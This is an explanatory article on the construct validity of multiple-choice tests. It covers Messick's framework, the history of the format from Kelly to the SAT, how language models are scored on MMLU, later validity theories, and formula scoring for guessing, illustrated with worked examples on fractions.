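# Construct validity of multiple-choice tests, for people and for language models

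## What a multiple-choice score is supposed to show

In a multiple-choice test, the test taker picks an answer to each question from a short list. Schools, universities, licensing boards and armies have used such tests for about a century to judge what people know or can do. More recently, AI researchers have used them to judge language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In both cases, the testers want to know about an attribute they can't observe directly, such as how well a pupil reads or how much medicine a model knows, and they take the score as a sign of it. Specialists in educational measurement call this attribute the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of that construct.

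### From one answer to a claim

A single question together with its options is an item. Here is one on fractions:

What is 1/2 + 1/3?
(A) 2/5 (B) 5/6 (C) 1/6 (D) 2/6

The question text is the stem. The correct answer, B, is the key. The other three options are distractors, which a careful item writer picks to match mistakes that pupils make. A pupil who adds the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately gets 2/5. Multiplying the fractions by mistake gives 1/6, and adding the top numbers while multiplying the bottom numbers gives 2/6.

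Suppose Maya earns a point by choosing B, 5/6, on an item that adds a fraction to 1/2. She also answers 15 of the other 19 items correctly, and her teacher writes home that Maya understands fractions. The point for B doesn't show how she chose it. She may have found a common denominator, guessed with one chance in four of being right, or noticed that the sum must be more than 1/2 and that 5/6 is the only option large enough. Her total of 16 out of 20 doesn't show whether her four errors were scattered across the test or she missed every item about division. The teacher's statement also covers problems, in and out of school, that Maya has never seen.

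Whether the shortcut through 5/6 should count against Maya depends on the claim her score is meant to support. If the claim is that she can add fractions with different denominators, her point is misleading. If the claim is that she understands fractions, a feel for their size is arguably part of what the teacher meant. The same mark on the same test can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. For this reason, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test. "A valid test" is shorthand for a test whose scores support a particular interpretation, for particular people, in a particular setting.

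Reliability is a separate matter: how consistently a test ranks the same test takers, whatever it measures. A test can be highly reliable and still invalid for its purpose. Imagine a teacher who writes 20 fraction problems in this style:

A haberdasher retains one half of a bolt of muslin and consigns one third of the remainder to an apprentice. What portion of the bolt does the apprentice receive?
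(A) 1/6 (B) 1/3 (C) 2/5 (D) 5/6

Four pupils take one version of the test and, a week later, a second version of the same kind. They then do the same calculations as bare sums that don't mention the haberdasher. The scores here are invented.

| Pupil | Word problems, first week | Word problems, second week | Bare sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Ben | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Chloe | 10 | 10 | 19 |
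| Dev | 6 | 7 | 18 |

The word problems ranked the four pupils in the same order both times, so the results were consistent. As a measure of skill with fractions, though, that order is badly wrong. Chloe and Dev are the best at the calculations but come last on the word problems because they do not know words like "consigns". Repeating the test would not reveal this problem, so it has to be compared with another measure.

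Specialists make that comparison in two ways. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of one construct. The word problems lack it, since they disagree with the bare sums. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with measures of other constructs. If the word problems ranked pupils almost exactly as a vocabulary test did, they would lack this too. Reliability is a much weaker requirement, but it still matters, because a test whose rankings change at random every week cannot measure anything well.

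### Messick's two threats

Messick grouped the ways a score can mislead into two kinds. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out important parts of the construct. If all 20 of Maya's items were additions, her score of 16 would support a claim about adding fractions, but not a claim that she can order fractions by size or explain why 1/3 is smaller than 1/2.

Construct-irrelevant variance, the opposite fault, consists of differences between scores that come from something other than the construct. Messick described this variance as reliable. Dev's trouble with English, for example, lowers his score every time he takes the test, so it looks the same in his scores as a stable lack of mathematical skill.

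Irrelevant influences can push a score in either direction. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes a task harder for some people for reasons that have nothing to do with the construct, and their scores come out too low. The haberdasher item is a case of it, and Messick's own example is much the same: heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge, which depress the scores of poor readers and of people with limited English. Construct-irrelevant easiness pushes scores up. It arises when clues in the format, or prior familiarity with the material, let somebody answer correctly without the knowledge at issue. For example:

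Mathematicians call 7/4 an
(A) proper fraction (B) improper fraction (C) mixed number (D) unit fraction

If a question ends in "an" and only option B fits after it, a pupil who has never heard of improper fractions can get the point by grammar alone. Similarly, a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test well may not need to read it.

Messick held that both threats are at work in every assessment, including practical tasks and portfolios. Some contamination in a multiple-choice test is therefore no reason to throw the test out, but it is worth finding out how much there is, whom it affects and which claim it damages. He also warned that people will disagree over what counts as irrelevant. American mathematics teachers, for example, had officially made skill at communicating mathematical ideas part of a broader construct, "mathematical power", though that skill might look like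 a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge. People could disagree about Maya's shortcut in the same way.

The word "variance" can be slightly misleading here. If every pupil in the class spots the "an", everyone gains a point and the ranking doesn't change, but the scores are then too high when compared with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark. Such comparisons are common with language models, whose scores developers often set beside those of human experts.

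### How the format spread

Multiple choice began largely as a way to make marking more reliable. Frederick Kelly, who worked at a teacher-training college in Kansas, had written his dissertation on how unreliable teachers' marks were, and he also wanted tests that took less time to give and score. According to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, he published his Kansas Silent Reading Test in 1915, in which children selected answers instead of composing them. In one item, children had to think about the peel of apples and oranges and draw a line around the name of the fruit with the thinner peel.

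Both of Messick's irrelevant influences already affect that item. A child who cannot read it has an even chance of choosing the right one of the two options by guessing, while a fluent reader who has never handled an orange may get it wrong.

Sources disagree about who invented the format. Clarke, Madaus and colleagues (2000), in *Retrospective on educational testing and assessment in the 20th century*, also credit Kelly but give the year as 1914, perhaps because of his dissertation, which the blog Hack Education dates to that year. *Reynold B. Johnson*, IBM's biography of the engineer, names Columbia University professor Benjamin Wood, and other accounts name Stanford graduate student Arthur Otis. The dated evidence favours Kelly, but Clauser and colleagues call his items only "two of the first" in print, so someone else may have been earlier.

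The First World War made the format familiar. When the United States entered the war in 1917, a committee under the psychologist Robert Yerkes set out to test recruits. Intelligence tests then generally needed one examiner for each person, which was impractical for an army. The committee modelled a group test, the Army Alpha, on unpublished work by Otis, and used multiple choice for most of it. The Army's psychologists reported examining 1,726,966 men by the end of the war. According to Clarke and colleagues, the format was attractive because a test could hold many more items and untrained clerks could score it quickly.

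Two psychologists who had worked on the Army Alpha, Henry Goddard and Carl Brigham, republished the results as arguments for eugenics. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the whole enterprise, ridiculing the conclusion that the average American adult had the intelligence of a 14-year-old and arguing that the testers' choice of time limits had shaped the results. The problem he saw in the time limits would later be called construct-irrelevant difficulty. Showing that the scores were consistent could not have answered his objection.

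Brigham then adapted the Army Alpha into the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) for the College Entrance Examination Board, which until then had examined applicants to American colleges by essay. Member colleges had complained that the marking was subjective. According to the College Board's *The SAT at 100*, some 8,040 students took the first SAT on June 23, 1926. It had 315 questions and a limit of 97 minutes, or about 18 seconds a question, and nobody expected the students to finish. By the late 1940s the Board had dropped its essay examinations, partly because studies found that the SAT predicted performance at college as well as the essays did. This finding supports using the scores in admissions, but it is much weaker evidence that they measured "aptitude", since many other things help a student do well at college.

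Machines then replaced the clerks. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Reynold (Rey) B. Johnson*, Johnson was a high school teacher in Michigan when he devised a way to score answer sheets by sensing pencil marks electrically in 1931. IBM hired him and released its 805 Test Scoring Machine in 1937. A high-speed scanner followed in 1955, and according to Clarke and colleagues, it became possible to test every student in a state for two or three dollars each. About 2 million students now take the SAT every year.

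### How a language model takes the test

AI researchers adopted multiple choice for much the same reason as Kelly. Free writing is hard to mark, and there was no agreed standard for marking a computer's writing. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives this reason for choosing the format of MMLU, which became the standard example of a multiple-choice benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

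MMLU has 15,908 items with four options each, in 57 subjects that range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the items by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States medical licensing examinations. One high school mathematics item is about how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer is 76. Anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets that both ends count will choose the distractor 75.

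The evaluator has to decide what counts as a language model's choice, because the model does not mark an answer sheet. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model writes by selecting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Evaluators have three main ways to get an answer from this process.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 a line naming the subject, up to five solved items as examples, and then the new item, ending with "Answer:". They compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and counted the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model never had to write anything. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.05, B 0.20, C 0.02 and D 0.03, and spreads the remaining 0.70 over all other tokens. The evaluator records B, although the model would probably have begun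 with something other than one of these letters if left to write freely.

Another way is to compare the option texts. The evaluator attaches each option in turn to the question and computes how probable the model finds that wording. For an option made of tokens t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ after a question q, this is

P(option | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × ... × P(tₙ | q, t₁, ..., tₙ₋₁).

Since no factor can exceed 1, long options tend to get lower probabilities than short ones, so evaluators often adjust for length. They can also leave the list of options out of the prompt. The model then can't compare the options the way Maya did when she ruled out everything below 1/2.

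In the third method, which is closest to what a person does, the model writes its answer and a program finds the choice in the text. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) describes this procedure for the version of MMLU in HELM, a framework that standardises the prompts for different models. A model that writes its answer can work through the problem before choosing a letter. It may also give no letter at all, so the evaluator needs a rule for scoring such responses, whereas comparing probabilities always yields a choice. The same model can get different scores under different methods, so an MMLU score is hard to interpret unless the method is known.

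Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on their test requires extensive world knowledge and problem-solving ability. For comparison, workers without special training, hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, got 34.5 percent right. Test takers at the 95th percentile score around 87 percent on the medical licensing examinations. The paper estimated that experts would score 89.8 percent across all 57 subjects, based partly on educated guesses. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, while three smaller versions scored near the 25 percent expected from blind guessing.

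UnifiedQA scored 48.9 percent on the test, beating GPT-3 with about a sixteenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Its developers had trained it further on other sets of questions and answers. The total scores don't show whether it knew more than GPT-3 or had simply had more practice at answering questions. A small check outside the test was more informative about GPT-3. The model could spell out the standard rule for the order of operations in arithmetic, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

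A medical candidate who scores 87 percent has also had years of supervised training, and examiners know from long experience what such candidates can do. A model with the same score has no such history. Messick's framework does not exclude machines, since he allowed scores to describe objects and institutions as well as persons. But he treated whether a score keeps its meaning from one population to another as an empirical question. Evidence that a licensing examination works for medical students is at best a reason to investigate whether it works for language models.

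Later models have surpassed GPT-3's result. In December 2023 Google reported 90.0 percent for Gemini Ultra, just above the expert estimate, and in 2024 Yubo Wang and colleagues released MMLU-Pro as a harder successor. Researchers still use the original MMLU as a common point of reference, though it no longer distinguishes well between the strongest models. *Position* counts MMLU among the most widely cited evaluation resources in the field, and it is the only one of the ten benchmarks examined there that dates from before 2024.

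## How the idea of construct validity developed

In the first half of the twentieth century, most testers had a simpler idea of validity than Messick later did. They chose a criterion, an outcome or another measure that the test ought to match, and calculated the correlation between it and the test scores. A correlation is 0 when two sets of scores have no straight-line relation and 1 when they rise together exactly along a straight line. The developer of a multiple-choice arithmetic test could correlate its scores with teachers' marks and, if the correlation was high, consider the test valid.

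### From a criterion to a construct

*Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes two definitions of validity from this period that do not fit together well. In 1927 Truman Kelley (not the Frederick Kelly who wrote the reading test) described the problem as "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". In 1946 J. P. Guilford wrote that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates".

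Guilford's rule would make the haberdasher word problems a valid test of anything that correlates with a large vocabulary, perhaps including parents' income. Kelley's question was whether they measure skill with fractions. Teachers' marks alone can't settle that, because marks are imperfect measures too. If marks partly reflect neatness, a test that measured arithmetic perfectly wouldn't fully agree with them, and could look less valid than one that also rewarded neatness.

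Between 1950 and 1954 a committee of the American Psychological Association (APA) worked out what developers should investigate before they publish a test. Its *Technical Recommendations* distinguished four types of validity. Suppose a developer wants to defend the fractions test on which Maya scored 16. For predictive validity, the developer correlates the scores with a later criterion, such as algebra marks the next summer. For concurrent validity, the developer correlates them with a criterion from about the same time, such as an interview in which each pupil explains how to add fractions. For content validity, the developer defines the range of fraction problems that the test is about and samples items from it systematically. Construct validity, the committee's new idea, applies when no criterion and no range of problems fully defines the attribute the test is meant to measure.

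A year later, two members of the committee, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the new idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They traced it to discussions of projective tests. In these tests, people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots, and nobody can say what outcome the scores should match.

Cronbach and Meehl's example of concurrent validity was a multiple-choice spelling test that takes the place of dictation. In dictation, a child hears "necessary" and writes it down, while in the multiple-choice form the child might have to pick it out from "neccessary", "necesary" and "neccesary". If the two sets of scores correlate highly, a school can use the quicker test to rank its spellers, though the correlation would be the same even if every child got ten more words right on that test. Cronbach and Meehl also warned against treating one test as a replacement for another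 in every respect unless the two correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variance of its own.

Reading comprehension has no standard measure equivalent to dictation. Cronbach and Meehl proposed instead to define a construct by the laws in which it occurs, and they called the connected set of laws a nomological network. Some laws connect constructs with each other, some connect constructs with observable behaviour, and some connect one observation with another. A small network for reading comprehension might include the claims that comprehension improves with reading lessons, that it depends partly on vocabulary, and that a child who has understood a story can retell it. From these claims, the developer of a multiple-choice reading test would predict that scores rise after a year of lessons, correlate moderately with scores on a vocabulary test, and are higher among children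 who retell stories well. Successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour are stronger evidence than several similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to account for them all.

Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, argued that a rise in multiple-choice scores after coaching counts in the test's favour if schoolwork also improves, and against it if only the scores improve. They also recommended watching people as they take a test, since a low mathematics score means something different if many errors come from misreading the questions. Scores on one test, Interpretation of Data, depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about.

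Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could usually express construct validity, but they showed how to put limits on it. The square of a correlation gives the proportion of variance two measures share. Suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity, so at most 84 percent can reflect it. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit is 0.60² = 36 percent. The lower limit is less certain because the correlation might partly reflect something other than creativity, such as a liking for puzzles.

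A failed prediction is harder to interpret. If reading scores did not rise after a year of lessons, the test might not measure comprehension, the theory might be wrong about lessons, or the study might have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers to revise either the test or the theory, as long as they then collected new data. They advised people who wanted to use the test for decisions to wait until predictions and data agreed. They also warned that "this way lies delusion" for a developer who privately blames the theory whenever it disagrees with the test, unless he goes on to work with a better theory.

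But psychology has few firm laws, and Cronbach and Meehl admitted that most networks were vague. A vague network rules out little, so a test developer can present almost any positive correlation as support. Cronbach later complained of the "raking together of miscellaneous correlations", a phrase Shepard (2016) quotes with approval in *Evaluating test validity*.

### Separating the subject from the format

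Two tests may also correlate because they ask their questions in the same way. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a combination of a trait, such as knowledge of history, and a method, such as multiple choice. Both affect scores. To separate their effects, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

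Suppose a school gives the same pupils a multiple-choice test and a written-answer test in each of two subjects, history and biology. These results are invented, with the reliability of each test in brackets.

| | History, multiple choice | Biology, multiple choice | History, written | Biology, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Biology, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
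| History, written | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Biology, written | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

In this example, half of the variance in every test comes from knowledge of the subject. In the multiple-choice tests, another 35 percent comes from skill with the format, such as a knack for ruling out options. In the written tests, 30 percent comes from skill at writing. The rest is chance. Knowledge of history and knowledge of biology correlate 0.5, while the two format skills have no relation to knowledge or to each other. The correlation between two tests is then the sum of what they share:

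- same subject, different formats: 0.50
- different subjects, different formats: 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25
- different subjects, both multiple choice: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.60
- different subjects, both written: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.55

When a written test replaces one of the two multiple-choice tests, the correlation between history and biology falls from 0.60 to 0.25, so more than half of the 0.60 comes from the shared format. A researcher who had only the multiple-choice tests could not see this and might conclude that pupils who know history mostly know biology too.

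Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for such a matrix. First, tests of the same subject in different formats should correlate well above zero, and 0.50 is arguably high enough. Second, this correlation should exceed the correlation between tests that differ in both subject and format, which is 0.25 here. Third, it should exceed the correlations between different subjects tested in the same format. The tests fail this condition because those correlations are 0.60 and 0.55, so a pupil's multiple-choice history score predicts their multiple-choice biology score better than their written history score. Fourth, the subjects should show the same pattern of correlations in every format, which takes at least three subjects to check.

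The formats also need to be really different. Suppose fast reading helps in both, and accounts for 10 of the 35 percentage points in the multiple-choice tests and 10 of the 30 in the written ones. Every correlation between formats then rises by 0.10. The two history tests now correlate 0.60 instead of 0.50, although neither measures history any better. The correlation between tests that share neither subject nor format also rises, from 0.25 to 0.35, so the gap between the two correlations stays the same. Campbell and Fiske therefore relied on comparisons within the matrix and were wary of interpreting a single correlation on its own.

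They found few real matrices, and most were discouraging. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Three parts of a test of "social intelligence", each using a different method, correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with each other. Their correlations with parts of a general mental test, which used still other methods, were slightly higher on the whole, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

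Agreement between two multiple-choice history tests is therefore weak evidence that either is valid. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum, with reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. What counts as method also depends on the tester's purpose. A psychologist who studies test-wiseness would want to measure the 35 percent and would treat knowledge of history as the nuisance. Researchers still use the matrix, and Marsh and colleagues published an extended version of the framework in 2026.

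### One concept with six aspects

Test developers had come to treat the types of validity as alternatives. They typically defended achievement tests by their content and employment tests by their predictions. A publisher could ask teachers whether the items in a multiple-choice mathematics test matched the syllabus, and check nothing else. Teachers who approved the content of the item on 7/4 could easily miss that the word "an" gives away the answer.

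Critics attacked this division from the 1970s on. Messick made the fullest case for treating validity as a single concept in a 1989 chapter of *Educational Measurement*, the field's standard handbook. He argued that evidence about content and evidence about criteria both belong to construct validity because both bear on what the scores mean. In his 1995 paper, he distinguished six aspects of construct validity, which apply to a multiple-choice test of fractions roughly as follows.

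| Aspect | Evidence in favour of the test |
|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the important kinds of fraction problem, and specialists approve of their relevance and quality |
| Substantive | Pupils really do reason about fractions when they answer |
| Structural | The scoring fits the way the skills combine, for example in whether strength in addition should make up for weakness in division |
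| Generalizability | Scores keep their meaning with other items, on other days and for other groups of pupils |
| External | Scores agree with other measures of skill with fractions, and agree less with vocabulary |
| Consequential | Using the scores has the intended effects, and nobody suffers because of a flaw in the test |

For the substantive aspect, Messick wanted evidence of how test takers actually answer the items, in addition to an expert's review. An expert can judge that an item calls for a common denominator, but can't tell from the item whether test takers look for one. Messick suggested asking them to think aloud, tracking their eye movements or timing their responses. If Maya had thought aloud, her shortcut to 5/6 would have been obvious.

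Messick allowed test developers to omit some forms of evidence if they could make a good argument that the rest was enough. This made the scheme workable, but developers had to decide which evidence a particular test needed most.

### From an answer to a decision

The measurement specialist Michael Kane proposed in 1992 that testers write out the reasoning that leads from a score to its use, and then investigate the assumptions that most need support. His original example was an algebra test that places college students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. Later versions of his approach divide the reasoning into a chain of inferences.

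The scoring inference goes from the options a student marks to a total score, and it fails if the answer key is wrong. Generalization goes from the score on these 30 items to the score the student would get on all items of the same kind. Extrapolation goes from items of this kind to the algebra students do in the calculus course, where they don't choose from four options. The decision then rests on the assumption that low scorers are better off in the remedial course and high scorers in calculus.

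The multiple-choice format most obviously threatens the extrapolation inference. A student who can't solve equations may still get full marks by substituting each option into the equation. Both earlier inferences hold, because the answer key is right and the student would do just as well on similar items. Checking the key and calculating the reliability would therefore not reveal the problem.

The placement decision needs its own evidence. As Shepard explains, Kane included the assumption that high scorers would not also benefit from the remedial course. If low scorers average 45 in calculus when they enter it directly and 65 when they take remedial algebra first, while high scorers average 75 either way, the placement makes sense. But if the remedial course would raise high scorers from 75 to 95, the college should give it to everybody, and the test would be useless for placement even if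 it measured algebra perfectly.

Messick found Kane's approach helpful but pointed out that a tester's argument may leave out the assumption that matters. He noted that Kane, in his example, never questioned the use of a total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Perhaps a college should require a minimum score in each skill that calculus depends on.

### Whether knowledge causes the score

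For Messick and Kane, validity depends on how well evidence and argument support an interpretation. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argued that it is a property of the test itself. By their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They concluded that researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

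This would require the developer of a multiple-choice test to explain how knowledge leads pupils to choose an answer, not just show that scores correlate with that knowledge. If every pupil knew biology exactly as well as history, a history test would correlate as highly with knowledge of biology as with knowledge of history, but it would not measure biology. The item on 1/2 + 1/3 offers the start of such an explanation, because its distractors match particular mistakes. If pupils who make one of these mistakes in their written work also pick the matching option, this is good evidence that their grasp of fractions causes their answers.

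The definition also keeps truth apart from evidence. A reading test might measure comprehension before anybody has shown that it does, and a well-supported interpretation might turn out to be false. In *Frankenstein's validity monster*, Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) objected that later theorists had merged truth and evidence. Some of the disagreement is about words. According to *Whose consensus is it anyway?*, many people, including specialists, still believe that the official definition concerns whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, when it concerns whether an interpretation is justifiable.

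Educational tests do not fit the causal definition well. Borsboom and Wijsen conceded that it is hard to say what single thing most of these tests measure, since they often cover a mixture of knowledge from different fields, but they did not see this as a reason to relax the definition. MMLU is an example of the difficulty, because it is not obvious that a total score across its 57 subjects corresponds to any single thing.

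Shepard raised a more damaging objection: scores have several causes. If both intelligence and practice on similar questions raise scores on an intelligence test, people would dispute the test's validity, and she thought the definition gave them no way to do so. She also said that the definition works only if the attribute accounts for all the variation in scores. The wording doesn't require that, but if the attribute has to explain only some of the variation, a multiple-choice test would be valid for measuring knowledge whether knowledge explained 90 percent of the variance and test-wiseness 10 percent, or the reverse. Borsboom and colleagues had already accepted that a valid test could be unreliable or biased, and they would investigate those faults under other names. Their definition is useful because it requires a causal account of scores, but it doesn't help much in choosing between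 two imperfect tests.

### Whether social consequences belong to validity

The causal definition also excludes the effects of testing on people's lives, and specialists have disagreed more sharply about this exclusion. Borsboom and Wijsen held that whether a test measures something is a scientific question, separate from the moral and political question of whether an employer may use it in hiring. In their view, good measurement can't make up for an unjust use, and an intelligence test doesn't measure any better because its use has benefited society. The testing specialist Gregory Cizek also wanted to separate validating an interpretation from justifying a use, and added that nobody had ever managed to combine the two in one overall judgement.

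Shepard replied that testers can't design a test without knowing its use. A reading test for comparing countries needs different items from one for diagnosing a child's difficulties, so it would be strange to ignore the use when judging the test. She also thought it was too late to narrow the meaning of "valid", because courts and the public already took it to mean adequate for a purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select employees for better jobs. The tests disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company had no evidence that they were related to the work. The Court held that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

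On the missing overall judgement, Shepard said that Cizek should have been looking for programmes of research rather than a single publication. Her examples include the studies of whether intelligence tests should be used to place children in special education. Placement is meant to give children more suitable teaching, so she argued that if the teaching in the special classes is poor, the test is not valid for placing children there, however well it measures their current abilities.

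Messick's position was more moderate than either side sometimes implies. He did not think that a harmful result by itself makes a test invalid. He saw a problem of validity if a group gets low scores because the test contains something irrelevant or omits something important, but a problem of social policy if the scores are accurate and a school uses them to deny the group good teaching.

Some consequences of testing matter under any of these definitions, even Borsboom's, because they change what causes the scores. Shepard cites a large body of research showing that high-stakes tests lead schools to practise the format, which raises scores without a matching rise in learning. A multiple-choice test that measured arithmetic well in its first year may therefore measure it less well in its fifth. Both sides agree that somebody should investigate the failure of the special classes, so they disagree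 mostly about whether to call it a failure of the test.

### The position today

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the successor to the 1954 recommendations, comes closest to an official view. The APA, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) issue it jointly. Their *History of the Standards* lists editions from 1966, 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014. The 1999 edition adopted the idea of a validity argument, and the 2014 edition keeps both interpretation and use in its definition of validity, so on the main points the *Standards* follows Messick and Kane rather than Borsboom.

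The 2014 *Standards* divide validity evidence into five sources: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. These resemble Messick's aspects, except that generalizability has no heading of its own. All five sources support a single concept of validity, and how much a developer needs of each depends on how the test will be used. To claim that a multiple-choice test shows how well pupils reason, a developer needs evidence about response processes above all. If a college uses the same test only to predict grades, relations to other variables matter more. Internal structure covers how the items relate to one another. If items meant to measure one skill fall into two unrelated groups, a single total score is hard to defend.

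The fifth edition of NCME's handbook, *Educational Measurement*, appeared in December 2025 and is dated 2026. Suzanne Lane and Scott Marion wrote its validity chapter, which comes before separate chapters on reliability and fairness in NCME's list of contents. In *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, an earlier paper based on the 1999 *Standards*, Lane stressed that collecting evidence begins before test development. For a multiple-choice test, this means defining the construct before writing the items, rather than finding a name afterward for whatever they measure.

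AERA, APA and NCME are revising the 2014 edition of the *Standards* and named a committee to do so in June 2024 (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025) reports that NCME's members asked for standards on technology-based testing, treatment of AI and automation, and attention to fairness throughout. The 2014 edition is still the most recent one in the three organisations' *Open Access Files*.

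## Guessing and the rules for scoring it

Suppose that all 20 items on Maya's test have four options. A pupil who has never heard of fractions would score 20 × 1/4 = 5 points on average by guessing blindly. About 1.4 percent of blind guessers will get 10 or more right, so if 1,000 pupils guess every answer, about 14 of them will reach half marks. Luck matters less on longer tests. On a test with 100 four-option items, fewer than one blind guesser in a million would get at least half right.

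The five expected points are a simple case of construct-irrelevant easiness. Random variation around those five points is a separate problem, which makes the test less reliable because a pupil who guesses well this week may guess badly next week.

### Subtracting the expected luck

The oldest remedy is to subtract the points the test taker probably gained by guessing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, traces it to the assumption that, on each item, a test taker either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options.

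Suppose someone knows K answers and guesses on G other items, each with k options. On average, G/k of the guesses are right and G(k − 1)/k are wrong. The number of right answers is therefore R = K + G/k, and the number of wrong answers is W = G(k − 1)/k. Dividing W by k − 1 gives G/k, which is the number of points gained by luck. Subtracting it from R leaves K, so the corrected score is

S = R − W/(k − 1).

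Items left blank count as neither right nor wrong. Someone who knows 60 of 100 four-option items and guesses the other 40 can expect 10 more right answers and 30 wrong ones. The raw score is 70, and the corrected score is 70 − 30/3 = 60.

If everyone answers every item, the correction can't change the ranking. With N items, W is N − R, and the formula becomes S = (kR − N)/(k − 1), which always rises with R. The correction does change comparisons with a fixed standard. GPT-3's MMLU score falls from 43.9 to 25.2 percent after correction, while the estimate for experts falls only from 89.8 to 86.4 percent.

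The assumption behind the formula fails when a test taker can rule out some options. Suppose the person who knows 60 answers can also eliminate two options on each of the other 40 items. Guessing between the remaining two gives 20 right and 20 wrong, so the corrected score is 80 − 20/3 = 73.3, although this person still knows only 60 answers. An exceptionally lucky blind guesser could hand in the same answer sheet and would also score 73.3.

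The correction can also make a score too low. A pupil who always adds the top numbers and the bottom numbers confidently picks 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 instead of guessing at random. If similar misconceptions led someone to a distractor on all 40 unknown items, the corrected score would be 60 − 40/3 = 46.7.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the know-or-guess assumption "usually totally implausible". He still favoured the formula under a different assumption, which Frary explains as people leaving blank only those items on which they would otherwise have guessed at random. This is an assumption about how people behave, so it can't be settled mathematically.

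### Willingness to guess

Under the correction, a blind guess on a four-option item gains nothing on average, since 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0. The average gain is 1/9 of a point after ruling out one option and 1/3 after ruling out two. Suppose two people both know 60 answers and can both rule out two options on each of the other 40 items. The one who answers everything can expect a score of 73.3, while the one who leaves the 40 items blank gets 60. Their knowledge is the same, so the difference of about 13 points comes from willingness to guess. If the second person is just as cautious on the next test, this difference is reliable construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense. The correction was meant to remove one irrelevant influence on scores, but it adds willingness to guess as another.

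*Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (1952) already listed partial knowledge and varying willingness to gamble among the things that weaken the correction formula. For years, instructions told people not to guess when unsure, which favoured those who guessed anyway. Later instructions encouraged guessing after ruling out an option, but according to Frary, surveys showed some people still believed guessing would lower their scores.

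How much cautious people lose by skipping items depends on how much they know about those items. Frary and a colleague found in 1977 that people who went back to the items they had skipped got more right than chance would predict, and that the gains were related to personality. A larger study in 1984 found no such advantage, although a 1986 reanalysis disputed this for part of the data. Frary concluded that formula scoring usually has little effect on reliability or validity. He thought it most defensible for very hard tests and for tests that few people finish, where many would otherwise fill in answers at random.

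Several economists have asked whether penalties for wrong answers put women at a disadvantage. An experiment in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* used practice questions from SAT history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions did worse.

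Evidence from real examinations is more mixed. When Chile removed the penalty from its national college entrance examination, the gap between men and women in skipped questions shrank, according to *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020). The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among strong candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. In *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021) studied about 10,000 mathematics tests that gave marks for blanks on half of the questions. Girls left more blanks on that half.

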